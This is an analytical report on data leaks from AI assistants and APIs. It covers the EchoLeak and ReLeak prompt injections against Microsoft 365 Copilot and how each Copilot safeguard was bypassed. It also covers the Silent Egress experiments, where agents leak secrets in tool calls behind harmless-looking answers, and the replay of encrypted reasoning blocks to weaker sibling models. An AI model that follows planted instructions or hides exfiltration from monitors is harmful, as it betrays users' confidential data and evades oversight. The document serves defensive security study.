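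| Attack | What the attacker changes | Stopped by authenticated encryption alone? | Stopped by adding context binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of EFAIL | The encrypted text | Yes | Yes |
| Direct exfiltration | The parts around it | No | Yes |
| Reply attacks | The sender's address, and often the parts around the text | No | Yes |

Mail servers make small changes to honest emails, such as breaking long lines, and the protection must not reject emails because of these changes. Schwenk and colleagues built a version of the protection for Thunderbird's OpenPGP add-on and sent messages through eleven mail providers. Only Outlook.com changed them enough to prevent legitimate decryption. Their version also stopped the published attacks they tested. It can't protect messages encrypted before it existed, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to have collected, because mail programs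 must still be able to open them.

No email standard had adopted the idea by 2023, according to Ising and colleagues. In *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security*, Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen (2025) advise developers on avoiding common failures, but the document does not change either standard. They write that the standards' flexibility "can trap users and cause surprising failures".

### Two kinds of decryption oracle

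Black and Urtubia warned against confusing an oracle that returns decrypted text with one that returns a single bit. Vaudenay's server is the second kind. It leaks information when it reports a failure, and an attacker has to send it many carefully chosen queries. The mail programs in EFAIL and the reply attacks returned whole messages while decrypting mail, displaying it and quoting it in replies, as their users wanted.

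A language model can be an oracle of either kind. If other software has placed protected data in the model's context window, the model can quote, translate or summarise that data for anyone whose request it follows. Encryption does not prevent this, because the data has already been decrypted. A model can also disclose a secret in small pieces if the secret affects whether it refuses, how long its answer is or how long it takes to respond. Context binding matters here too, particularly when a provider gives a client encrypted reasoning to send back later.

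Limiting the number of queries helps only against an oracle that leaks slowly. At 128 queries per byte, a padding attack needs about 256,000 queries to decrypt a private message of 2,000 one-byte characters. A server that allowed 100 queries an hour would make the attack take more than three months, but the same limit would not stop a model from repeating the message in its first reply.

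## Microsoft 365 Copilot and leaks through outgoing links

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, including Outlook, Word and Teams. It answers questions using a company's mail and files, so its context window often contains private text that other software has decrypted. In January 2025, researchers found that an outsider could make Copilot send some of that text to a server the outsider chose, just by emailing an employee.

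### A stranger's email beside private files

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context window. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the search covers the user's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites, where companies keep shared documents. The search runs with the user's permissions, so employees get answers only from material they could open.

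Suppose a manager asks Copilot about a supplier's contract. The search might return the contract, two emails from the legal department and a message from an unknown sender who mentions the supplier. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in that employee's mailbox. The model receives all four documents as one stream of text.

The program that displays Copilot's answer turns some of the text into links and loads pictures from web addresses in the answer. If a picture's address contained a private fact, loading the picture would send that fact to whoever runs the server at that address, as happened with decrypted email in EFAIL.

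### Private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outgoing channel. An outgoing channel is any path by which data can leave the system, such as a message, a web request or a loaded image.

The leak fails if any one of the three is missing. An assistant without private data has nothing to reveal, and one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions. Without an outgoing channel, a deceived model can repeat the private data only to the user, who was already allowed to read it. Closing the channel therefore prevents theft, but the model might still mislead the user or delete a file.

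Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The companies fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. This channel is often the only part of the attack a company can remove, because an office assistant has to read private files and mail from strangers. But there are many channels to close, and even a link that the user has to click is enough to leak data.

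An earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot depended on the user clicking a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in the link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July. Amazon addressed a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

### How EchoLeak got past four safeguards

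In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack that did not need a click from the user. They named it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia, who leads the research team, published the team's account of the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the public evidence in *EchoLeak* but did not reproduce the attack.

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind and put several safeguards in the way.

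| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Keep prompt injections away from the model | The email read like a request to the employee |
| Filter on Copilot's answers | Remove links to outside sites | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| List of approved picture sources | Stop the browser from loading pictures from other sites | A Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
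| References to sources | Show the user which documents Copilot had used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

A better classifier would not easily have prevented the first failure because, as Ravia points out, the email's instructions could just as well have been meant for the employee.

The user did not have to click anything because browsers load pictures automatically. The browser blocked requests to the attacker's server, which was not on the approved list, but allowed requests to Teams. The Teams service then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the private text. Teams was therefore a second confused deputy, because it used its own network access to make a request for the attacker that the browser would have blocked. An earlier version of the attack went through SharePoint, but the user first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

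Such attacks are usually called "zero-click", but they can still depend on something the user does. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's account it retrieved the email when the user asked a related question. The researchers wrote the email so that questions on various topics would bring it up. The attack could then expose anything in the context window, including the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for the question. How much an attacker got would have depended largely on what the employee was working on.

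### A leak in which every search was permitted

The employee was allowed to read every document Copilot retrieved, so each search would have passed a per-call authorization check. Siu and colleagues' formal definition of a confused deputy would also exclude this case, as it did the case of the hotel operator's agent that followed a guest's note. In both cases the instruction came from someone with no right to the data.

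Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions no matter who starts it, so a less privileged program can use it to reach protected files. On this view, an email from outside the company should not control what Copilot does with the company's internal data. Enforcing that rule requires information-flow control, which is software that tracks where text came from and where it may go.

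### The repair and the question of victims

Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April 2025 but found related problems in May, according to Goldman. It finished the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the fix took five months, which was "on the (very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing some links and embedded pictures from incoming outside content, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

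Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. The copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) calls the flaw "fully mitigated" and lists it as not exploited. Microsoft also told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia knew of no victims.

No evidence contradicts this, but it depends mostly on Microsoft's word. Microsoft was well placed to check because the final version of the attack sent its requests through Microsoft's own Teams service, whereas victims would have seen at most a broken image. Ravia thinks organisations using Copilot were very likely at risk until the fix, because their administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

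Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Under both ratings, the attacker needs no account and no help from the user. In its rating, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft also classified the flaw's effects as spreading beyond the faulty component, which raises the score.

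Reddy and Gujral expect that marking outside text as untrusted would not prevent an automatic leak like EchoLeak's, but that restricting the addresses the browser can contact would. The prediction is reasonable, but they ran no experiments, and Microsoft already had such a restriction in place. A list of approved sites works only if none of them forwards requests to sites outside the list.

### Three more routes in 2026

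On 3 December 2026, the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each begins with an email that can stay unread in the inbox. Data could leave through a picture's address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's documentation had described the environment where Copilot runs code as blocking outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

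In the picture attack, the request reached the attacker's server through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Bing was on the list of approved picture sources that Ravia had published the year before. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams, but attackers could apparently use Bing instead.

Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in saying so, but other researchers also found leaks in Copilot in 2026. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (ThaiCERT, 2026) describes one from June that used a link on a Microsoft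 domain, so the link looked safe to phishing filters.

### Silent Egress: a harmless answer and a hidden request

An agent that can make web requests can leak data without the user's browser loading a picture. In a 2025 case called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail account and then visit a web address with the data it found included in it. The request came from the service's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it.

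In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of leak happened in a small test system at eBay. Their agent automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned and added the page's title, description and text to its context window, which also contained invented secrets. The user always asked for a summary of the page, but the page contained an instruction to send a secret to the researchers' collection server.

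They tested only one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small, freely available model. They put the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. With 30 runs of each combination, that made

4 × 2 × 2 × 30 = 480 runs.

| How the page asked for the secret | Runs | Runs in which the agent contacted the server |
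|---|---|---|
| In one request | 240 | 238 |
| In four pieces | 240 | 185 |
| Total | 480 | 423 (88.1 per cent) |

In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's visible answer looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423. The private text was in a tool call that the agent made before it answered. In EchoLeak, the private text was in the answer itself, where a better filter could have caught it.

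The 88.1 per cent figure includes any contact with the server, whether or not the request contained the secret. This makes little difference in the single-request runs, because the first request contained secret data in about 232 of 240. The figures for split secrets are less reliable. Lan and colleagues report that a piece of the secret appeared in the first request in 26.3 per cent of runs, but among the first three requests in only 15.8 per cent. By their definition this is impossible, since the first three requests include the first. Splitting the secret clearly made the attack less dependable, but it is unclear how much harder it made the leak to detect.

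They also ran 120 trials with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the server. They take this as evidence that outgoing traffic is a reliable sign of an attack. But a harmless page would not have given the agent the server's address, so the result was almost guaranteed. The comparison does not measure how often a monitor raises false alarms when agents make ordinary web requests, which a company would need to know.

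### Which controls stopped the requests

Lan and colleagues then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 20 |
| Markers around web content | 30 |
| Both the instruction and the markers | 17 |
| List of approved sites | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 0 |
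| Filter for words such as "password" | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 |

The markers made no difference for this model, although Reddy and Gujral had suggested that similar markers could have blocked EchoLeak. The list of approved sites succeeded most clearly. The agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but software outside the model blocked every request.

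The two content filters are harder to assess. With the word filter, the agent apparently attempted only seven requests, and with the filter for random text it attempted none. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text because of the monitoring, but the filter examined requests after the model had written them, so it should not have affected whether the model wrote one. The low counts may instead be due to how the experiment recorded attempts.

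Even the approved list faced only an easy test, because the collection server's address was obviously not on it. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could send data through a trusted site instead, as EchoLeak did through Teams. They also doubt that people can usefully approve each request, because users often cannot tell whether a "connectivity verification" is genuine. Reddy and Gujral are more optimistic about human approval, but neither paper tested it.

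The leak rate of 88.1 per cent comes from a small model with minimal instructions and secrets in plain view, so it should not be read as an estimate for commercial assistants. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any. Claude and GPT-5.6 resisted every injection in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, which is some evidence against the argument. The approved list is useful either way because it works the same whatever the model requests.

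### When Copilot may read an encrypted file

Many companies protect their most important documents individually. In Microsoft's system, an employee or administrator can give a file a sensitivity label such as "Confidential". The label can encrypt the file and specify what each person can do with it. The usage rights that matter for Copilot are VIEW, which lets a person open and read the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text from it.

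Microsoft lets Copilot summarise a file encrypted by a label only if the user has both rights. If the user has only VIEW, Copilot can link to the file but not summarise it. The rule is sensible because a summary takes text out of the file, and someone who may not copy a document should not be able to get around that by asking an assistant.

The rule lets Copilot access many encrypted files. The default permission level for a new encrypting label includes EXTRACT, and so does the "Encrypt-Only" option for email, though "Do Not Forward" does not. The person who encrypted a file always has the EXTRACT right for it.

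Copilot does not always require EXTRACT. If someone encrypts a file separately from its label, Copilot's chat can return the contents to a user who has only VIEW. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use an encrypted document in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the company has set up data loss prevention (DLP) rules there, which govern where sensitive material may go.

Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the access rights of the person asking but not those of the channel's other members. It could therefore summarise a file for colleagues who are not allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking that this can happen, and administrators can turn the agent off.

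### A protected file and an unprotected answer

Once Copilot has retrieved an encrypted file for a user allowed to open it, the file's encryption does not apply to the model's output. Microsoft tries to protect the output with labels instead. Microsoft says that when Copilot creates a new document from labelled ones, the new document inherits the highest-priority label and its protection settings. If Copilot cannot apply the label, it does not add the text.

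This works for documents inside Microsoft's system, but not for a web address. Suppose a finance director with full rights to an encrypted plan for buying a competitor asks Copilot to summarise it. Copilot also retrieves a stranger's email containing instructions like those in EchoLeak, and follows them by putting the purchase price into the address of a picture. The file keeps its encryption and label, but Copilot has acted as a decryption oracle, giving the price to a stranger who cannot open the plan and never obtains the key.

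The rule about usage rights would not prevent this, because the director has both VIEW and EXTRACT. To protect the plan, the company has to close the outgoing channel or keep the plan out of the context window.

### Confidential emails that Copilot should have skipped

Companies can use a DLP policy to keep Copilot from processing anything with a particular label, encrypted or not. In early 2026 that exclusion failed for some email. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up confidential messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had reported the problem on 21 January. By 10 February Microsoft was distributing a fix, and it expected to finish by the 24th.

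The Office365ITPros article describes its author's test of the policy after the fix had arrived. Copilot replied that it had found a relevant email but could not disclose the contents. The article suggests that Microsoft should have caught the fault earlier, since Sent Items is an obvious place to test a rule about confidential mail.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already allowed to see. This is plausible because the users had written the messages themselves. In a fuller statement to the BBC, which GMX republished, Microsoft conceded that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content.

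Microsoft's first point addresses only what users could see. The exclusion also keeps confidential text out of a context window that may contain a stranger's instructions. While the exclusion was failing, an attack like EchoLeak could have reached the confidential messages. Nobody has reported such an attack, and Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak months earlier, but it did not fix the first of the ReLeak flaws until September 2026.

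Microsoft has since widened its exclusions. It announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April the policies would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stored them. For the most sensitive files, it offers Double Key Encryption, which prevents Copilot from reading them even when the user has them open.

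Another option is a label setting that stops Office programs from sending a file's contents to Copilot and other online services. Microsoft extended it to more services in June 2026. According to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026), the setting also disables suggested replies and text predictions, and in classic Outlook it disables the checks for possible DLP violations.

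## Encrypted reasoning returned to the client, 2026

The attackers in EFAIL had copies of encrypted messages and needed a mail program with the key to open them. In 2026, researchers found a similar arrangement in the model APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three encrypted their models' private reasoning and gave it to the customer, who had to send it back with the next request. The companies kept the keys, but their servers would also decrypt the text in other conversations, for other customers and often for other models.

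### Why providers hide the reasoning and then hand it over

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can include abandoned ideas, passages from documents and tool results, and the user usually sees only a summary.

Providers hide the full reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. The reasoning gives the student model the method as well as the result. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) also argues that distillation is a safety risk, because someone who copies a model's abilities may not copy its safeguards.

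The reasoning may also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Providers train their models to keep such information out of answers, but training the reasoning in the same way could make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour, because a model penalised for what it writes there may stop writing it without changing what it does.

Providers send the reasoning to the customer because their servers often keep nothing between requests. The customer's program, which connects through an application programming interface (API), then has to send the whole conversation each time. Suppose a coding agent works out a plan and asks to open a file. The file arrives with the next request, but by then the server no longer has the reasoning that contained the plan.

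The provider therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted block. The customer's program can't read the block, but stores it and sends it back later. The server then decrypts it and puts the text in the model's context window. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) compares the block to a web cookie that holds a visitor's entire session in encrypted form. A website can instead keep the session in its own database and give the browser only a number for looking it up.

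*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) lists three purposes of the design. Encryption keeps the reasoning confidential, and authentication stops the customer from altering it to steer the model. Leaving storage to the customer saves the provider the expense of a database and suits customers who pay for a service that retains none of their data.

### What a valid tag proves

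The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption with associated data. To make a block, the server computes

(C, T) = Enc(K, N, A, M),

where K is the secret key, N is a value used only once, and M is the reasoning. C is the encrypted text and T is the tag. The associated data, A, is information that the server does not encrypt but includes when it computes the tag, such as the version of the format. When the block comes back, the server recovers M only if the tag matches everything else.

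This rules out padding attacks. It also prevents a customer from writing reasoning of their own and passing it off as the model's.

As in direct exfiltration, however, a valid tag proves only that the block is genuine, not that the person returning it is the one who received it or that it belongs in the current conversation. To establish both, the provider would need the context binding that Schwenk and colleagues proposed for email, with the tag also covering the user and the conversation.

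Information in the block is useful only if the server acts on it. Some providers' blocks had a header naming the model that wrote them, but the servers still accepted the blocks for other models.

### Replay across conversations and accounts

The cryptographer Matthew Green described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) how an error message led to the discovery. Green was setting up an agent when it reported a problem with a signature in a "thinking" block. The signature suggested that tampering would matter, so Green spent a weekend testing what OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers would accept.

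Every attempt to alter a block produced an error, but unaltered blocks were accepted when Green resent them later in the same conversation, in a different conversation, or from a different account. At OpenAI, one model's blocks also worked with other models. Anthropic's models were more restrictive in these tests.

The server had decrypted any block it accepted, but the model might still have ignored the contents. To check, Green had a model reason about a social security number in one session, then sent the encrypted block to a new session on another account. The number appeared in the new session's output, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned it.

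Green inferred that each provider was probably using one global key for all users' reasoning. This is the simplest explanation, but the tests do not quite establish it. A provider with a separate key for each account could still accept a block sent from the wrong account if its server chose the key from a label on the block without checking who sent it. Panfilov and colleagues reached the same conclusion as Green from their own experiments, but noted that no provider had described its cryptography in detail as of July 2026. In either case, the server decrypted blocks without checking whose they were.

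That made the server a confused deputy, because it used its own key on a block the requester had chosen. But Green could not reliably read secrets this way. If the original session included an instruction to keep something from the user, the model mostly followed it in later sessions too.

Green reported the replays to both companies, along with separate results on what the length and timing of reasoning reveal. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the findings, and Green's scripts reached it too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision reasonable but advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts, without waiting for someone to find a serious use for the replays.

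Anthropic's answer was defensible given the evidence it had, since Green had mostly recovered things that a model would repeat. But it left the blocks confidential only as long as the model did not reveal their contents, and an attacker could choose which model to query.

### A less guarded sibling

Panfilov and colleagues published the working attack in August. Providers train their most capable models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and may also scan the output for it. They also sell cheaper, weaker models, which often have less of this training. The researchers gave an encrypted block from a strong model to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model to write out its contents. They demonstrated this with models from all three providers.

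The strong model never received a request to disclose anything, so its training to refuse such requests had no effect. A provider that watched only the strong model for suspicious requests would have seen an ordinary question and answer. The disclosure happened later, in a request to a model the provider had less reason to watch.

Three kinds of portability made the attacks possible, and each has legitimate uses.

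| A block could move between | Legitimate use | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Editing or shortening a conversation | Putting the block where a model can be induced to disclose it |
| Users | Continuing a run that someone else has shared | Reading reasoning from another person's session |
| Models | Switching to a cheaper model partway through | Choosing the model least likely to refuse |

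Suppose that R(s) is the set of models able to read a block written by model s, and p(m) is the chance that an attacker can get model m to disclose it. An attacker who can choose freely will succeed with probability

max p(m), taken over every m in R(s).

If six models share a key, a block written by one can be disclosed by another. Five of them might each disclose a block once in a thousand attempts, while the sixth does so half the time. Any block the sixth can read then has a one in two chance of being disclosed on each attempt, whichever model wrote it. Improving the other five would not change this, because the protection of every such block depends on the least guarded model.

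A provider can also weaken its protection just by releasing a cheap new model that can read old blocks. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise providers to pay close attention to their weakest and oldest models. Providers can evidently keep blocks separate between models, because one of the newest models in the study produced blocks that none of its sibling models could use.

The price would not have deterred a competitor. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks, each requiring 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, would cost about $720. Tokens are the word fragments by which providers measure and charge for text.

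The researchers also showed that blocks could contain information a model had withheld from its answer. In one test, a model gave harmless advice to car manufacturers about preventing theft, but its recovered reasoning described how thieves exploit particular weaknesses, which a filter that checked only the answer would have missed.

### Whether the recovered text was accurate

Nobody outside the companies had the original reasoning, so the researchers could not compare the two texts directly. They compared lengths instead. They gave each model 120 programming problems and calculated

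tokens in the recovered text ÷ reasoning tokens reported by the provider.

The provider's token count should be reliable because customers pay by the token. Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of recovered length to reported length was 1.00 for each of the three providers, and that between 82 and 89 per cent of the recovered texts were within 5 per cent of the reported length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary the provider showed the customer.

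These results make it very unlikely that the weaker models were merely summarising, because a model that invented or paraphrased the reasoning would have had no obvious way to match the original length so consistently. Matching lengths are much weaker evidence that individual details are correct, since a recovered text could have the right length and still contain a wrong digit in a password. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm every token.

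### Extraction at scale in July 2026

Others were using the same weakness before the paper appeared. OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July, less than five weeks after Green's post, though the timing does not show that the operators got the idea from it. OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). The company says it stopped the campaign on 28 July, by which time it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

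The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write it out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

During the two busiest days, users sent an average of only four prompts each. A limit on prompts per user would hardly have slowed the campaign, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern across thousands of accounts.

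OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* correctly stresses that the operators "did not break our encryption". As in Vaudenay's attack, they did not need to, because OpenAI's own systems decrypted the blocks for them.

### Secrets in published session logs

So far the harm fell mainly on the provider, whose reasoning a competitor could copy. But the blocks also contained customers' information, and some customers had posted the blocks online.

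Developers and researchers publish logs of agent sessions so that others can study or reproduce the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They then used a language model to search the decoded text for private information.

They found a leak in 1,028 blocks, or 0.3 per cent. Because the average session had 47 blocks, a much larger share of sessions, 4.9 per cent (328), leaked at least one sensitive item.

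Some of the sessions came from benchmarks, which are standard tests of agents' abilities. A benchmark may give the agent an invented person's name, passport and payment card to test whether it can book a flight. These details inflate the count of personal information but harm nobody, so the totals for genuine users need to be separate from the totals for all sources.

| | All sources | Genuine user sessions |
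|---|---|---|
| Distinct sensitive items | 912 | 704 |
| Credentials | 182 | Including 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys |
| Personal information | 367 | Including 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses |

A developer who removed every password from the readable part of a log could still have published one in an encrypted block. Software that searches for secrets can't find them in encrypted text, and the developer had no key to decrypt the block and check it. The only safe option was to delete the encrypted blocks, but then nobody else could continue the session with its reasoning intact.

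Asking an agent to remove private details from a session could create another copy of them. The model often listed the details in its hidden reasoning to work out what to remove, and that list went into a new encrypted block even though the visible log was clean.

Of the 704 items from genuine users, 640 also appeared at least in part in the visible conversation, so anyone reading the log might have found them without decrypting anything. The other 64 were entirely absent from the visible conversation, and are the better measure of what the encrypted blocks added to the exposure.

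The researchers suggest that those items came from the model's memory of earlier sessions, or that users had deleted them from the visible text. The weaker model may also have made some of them up while transcribing, since an invented password would be absent from the conversation too. Green had found that models readily invent system prompts when pressed for one. The length comparison cannot rule this out. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them, which was responsible but makes the count hard to check.

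The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, because companies' agents work with sensitive systems and nobody cleans those logs for publication. This is plausible, though they did not measure it. An attacker would first need to obtain the logs, but a company that thought the encrypted parts were safe might not have protected the logs well.

Because the encrypted blocks were portable, an attacker could also plant instructions in a block that a victim's model would later treat as its own earlier reasoning.

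### What each repair costs

Leaks from published logs and the copying of a provider's reasoning need different fixes. Making an encrypted block work only for its original user protects that user's secrets from strangers, but it does not stop a competitor from paying for an account and decoding the blocks it receives. To prevent that, the provider has to control which model reads the block and in what setting.

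| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on the provider's server | Customers holding the reasoning in any form | A database, a more complicated service, and retention of data that some customers want deleted |
| Binding to the user | Use of a block by anyone else | Shared sessions lose their reasoning |
| Binding to the conversation | Use of a block in a different conversation | Ordinary editing can make a block invalid |
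| Rejection across models | Disclosure by a less guarded sibling | A customer who switches models loses the reasoning |
| Deletion after each turn | Any later use of the reasoning | The model has to start its reasoning again |

With server-side storage, the customer receives only a random identifier. Panfilov and colleagues write that this fundamentally rules out replay, but it does so only if the server checks who presents the identifier. Otherwise, someone who found one in a published log could use it as they would have used the block. The advantage is that the provider can delete the stored reasoning, whereas it cannot recall a block that customers have copied.

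Binding a block to its user is the easiest of these repairs. The provider adds an account number to the associated data and compares it with the account making the request. The customer's login already identifies that account, so the server needs no new database.

Binding to a conversation is harder. The paper proposes a chain in which the associated data of each block depends on the block before it:

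Aₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(Mₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁).

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and ‖ joins pieces of text. Mₙ is the reasoning in block n, and the two salts are extra values mixed into the fingerprints. If someone moves a block to follow a different one, the fingerprint no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can still replay an entire conversation in its original order. The chain makes copying harder, because a single block is no longer enough, but it does not make the model less likely to reveal what it reads in the conversation.

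It also interferes with normal work, because customers branch a conversation to try two approaches, remove old turns to save money, or move to a cheaper model once the difficult part is over. The researchers suggest that the server use a Merkle tree to keep a single fingerprint for all the blocks in a session, so that it can still verify the remaining blocks after the customer deletes some. The server would then have to store a little information about each session, which the original design avoided.

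They also propose that a server never accept the same block twice. This is hard to reconcile with an API in which the customer's program resends the block with every later request. The server would have to record which blocks it had received and distinguish a replay from the normal repetition of a conversation.

Rejecting reasoning blocks from other models is the most direct way to prevent a less guarded model from the same provider from being used to reveal their contents. However, it makes it harder for customers to change models partway through a task, and for the provider to redirect a request when one model is unavailable. Deleting the reasoning after each turn is simpler, and several providers already offer it. It suits a chat that consists of separate questions better than an agent in the middle of a long task. The researchers did not measure how much worse a model performs without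 its earlier reasoning, so it is hard to judge how much the deletion would matter.

None of the bindings protects blocks that people have already published, because those blocks contain no record of the user or conversation. The provider has to retire the old keys and refuse to decrypt anything encrypted with them. Legitimate customers could then not resume their old sessions, so the researchers propose a transition period in which the original owner could have blocks reissued. Retiring a key cannot undo earlier disclosures, so users should also replace any password or API key that appeared in a session they shared.

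### The August repair and the route it missed

All three providers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the researchers' attacks no longer worked. The providers had tightened their checks, for instance by adding session information to a block so that it was valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, noted the fix with some regret because the recovered text had given outsiders a rare look at how these models reason.

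OpenAI's repair left another way to recover the reasoning. Its API can shorten a long conversation by having a model condense it into a single encrypted item, a process called compaction. According to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026), the security company Xint found that such an item could carry a model's reasoning, which could then be recovered through a different model. Compaction ran on the model that had written the reasoning, so it passed the new check, and OpenAI had not restricted which models could read the encrypted item.

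Xint found the flaw in August, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October. The August repair had protected one kind of encrypted item, but the same text could end up in another kind. A binding on the reasoning also has to cover everything the provider makes from it, including summaries.

OpenAI has since tied reasoning more closely to the conversation. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), the API now drops reasoning if the customer edits an earlier message. Developers who edit for legitimate reasons lose the reasoning just as attackers do. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to leave the earlier part of a conversation unchanged if they want to keep the reasoning that follows.

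### The model must be able to read its own reasoning

Even with perfect binding, the server has to decrypt a model's earlier reasoning and put it in the context window for the model to continue from it. After that, only the model's refusals and any output filters keep the text from the user. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best, and warn users never to rely on an encrypted block to protect secrets.

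OpenAI's own tests show how much can depend on that last layer. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI chose the attacks, and even a low success rate matters when an attacker can try often. With the 16,000 prompts of 24 and 25 July, the operators would have recovered about 32 pieces of reasoning at the lower rate and more than 8,600 at the higher one.

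OpenAI also scans the values in tool calls before returning them to the customer. Without this check, a model could refuse to disclose its reasoning in an answer but still write it into a tool call, as the agent in *Silent Egress* did with its secrets.

### Whether to encrypt the reasoning at all

OpenAI considers exact reasoning valuable enough to justify these measures. It trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. A competitor could use the same method to copy skills that are dangerous if misused.

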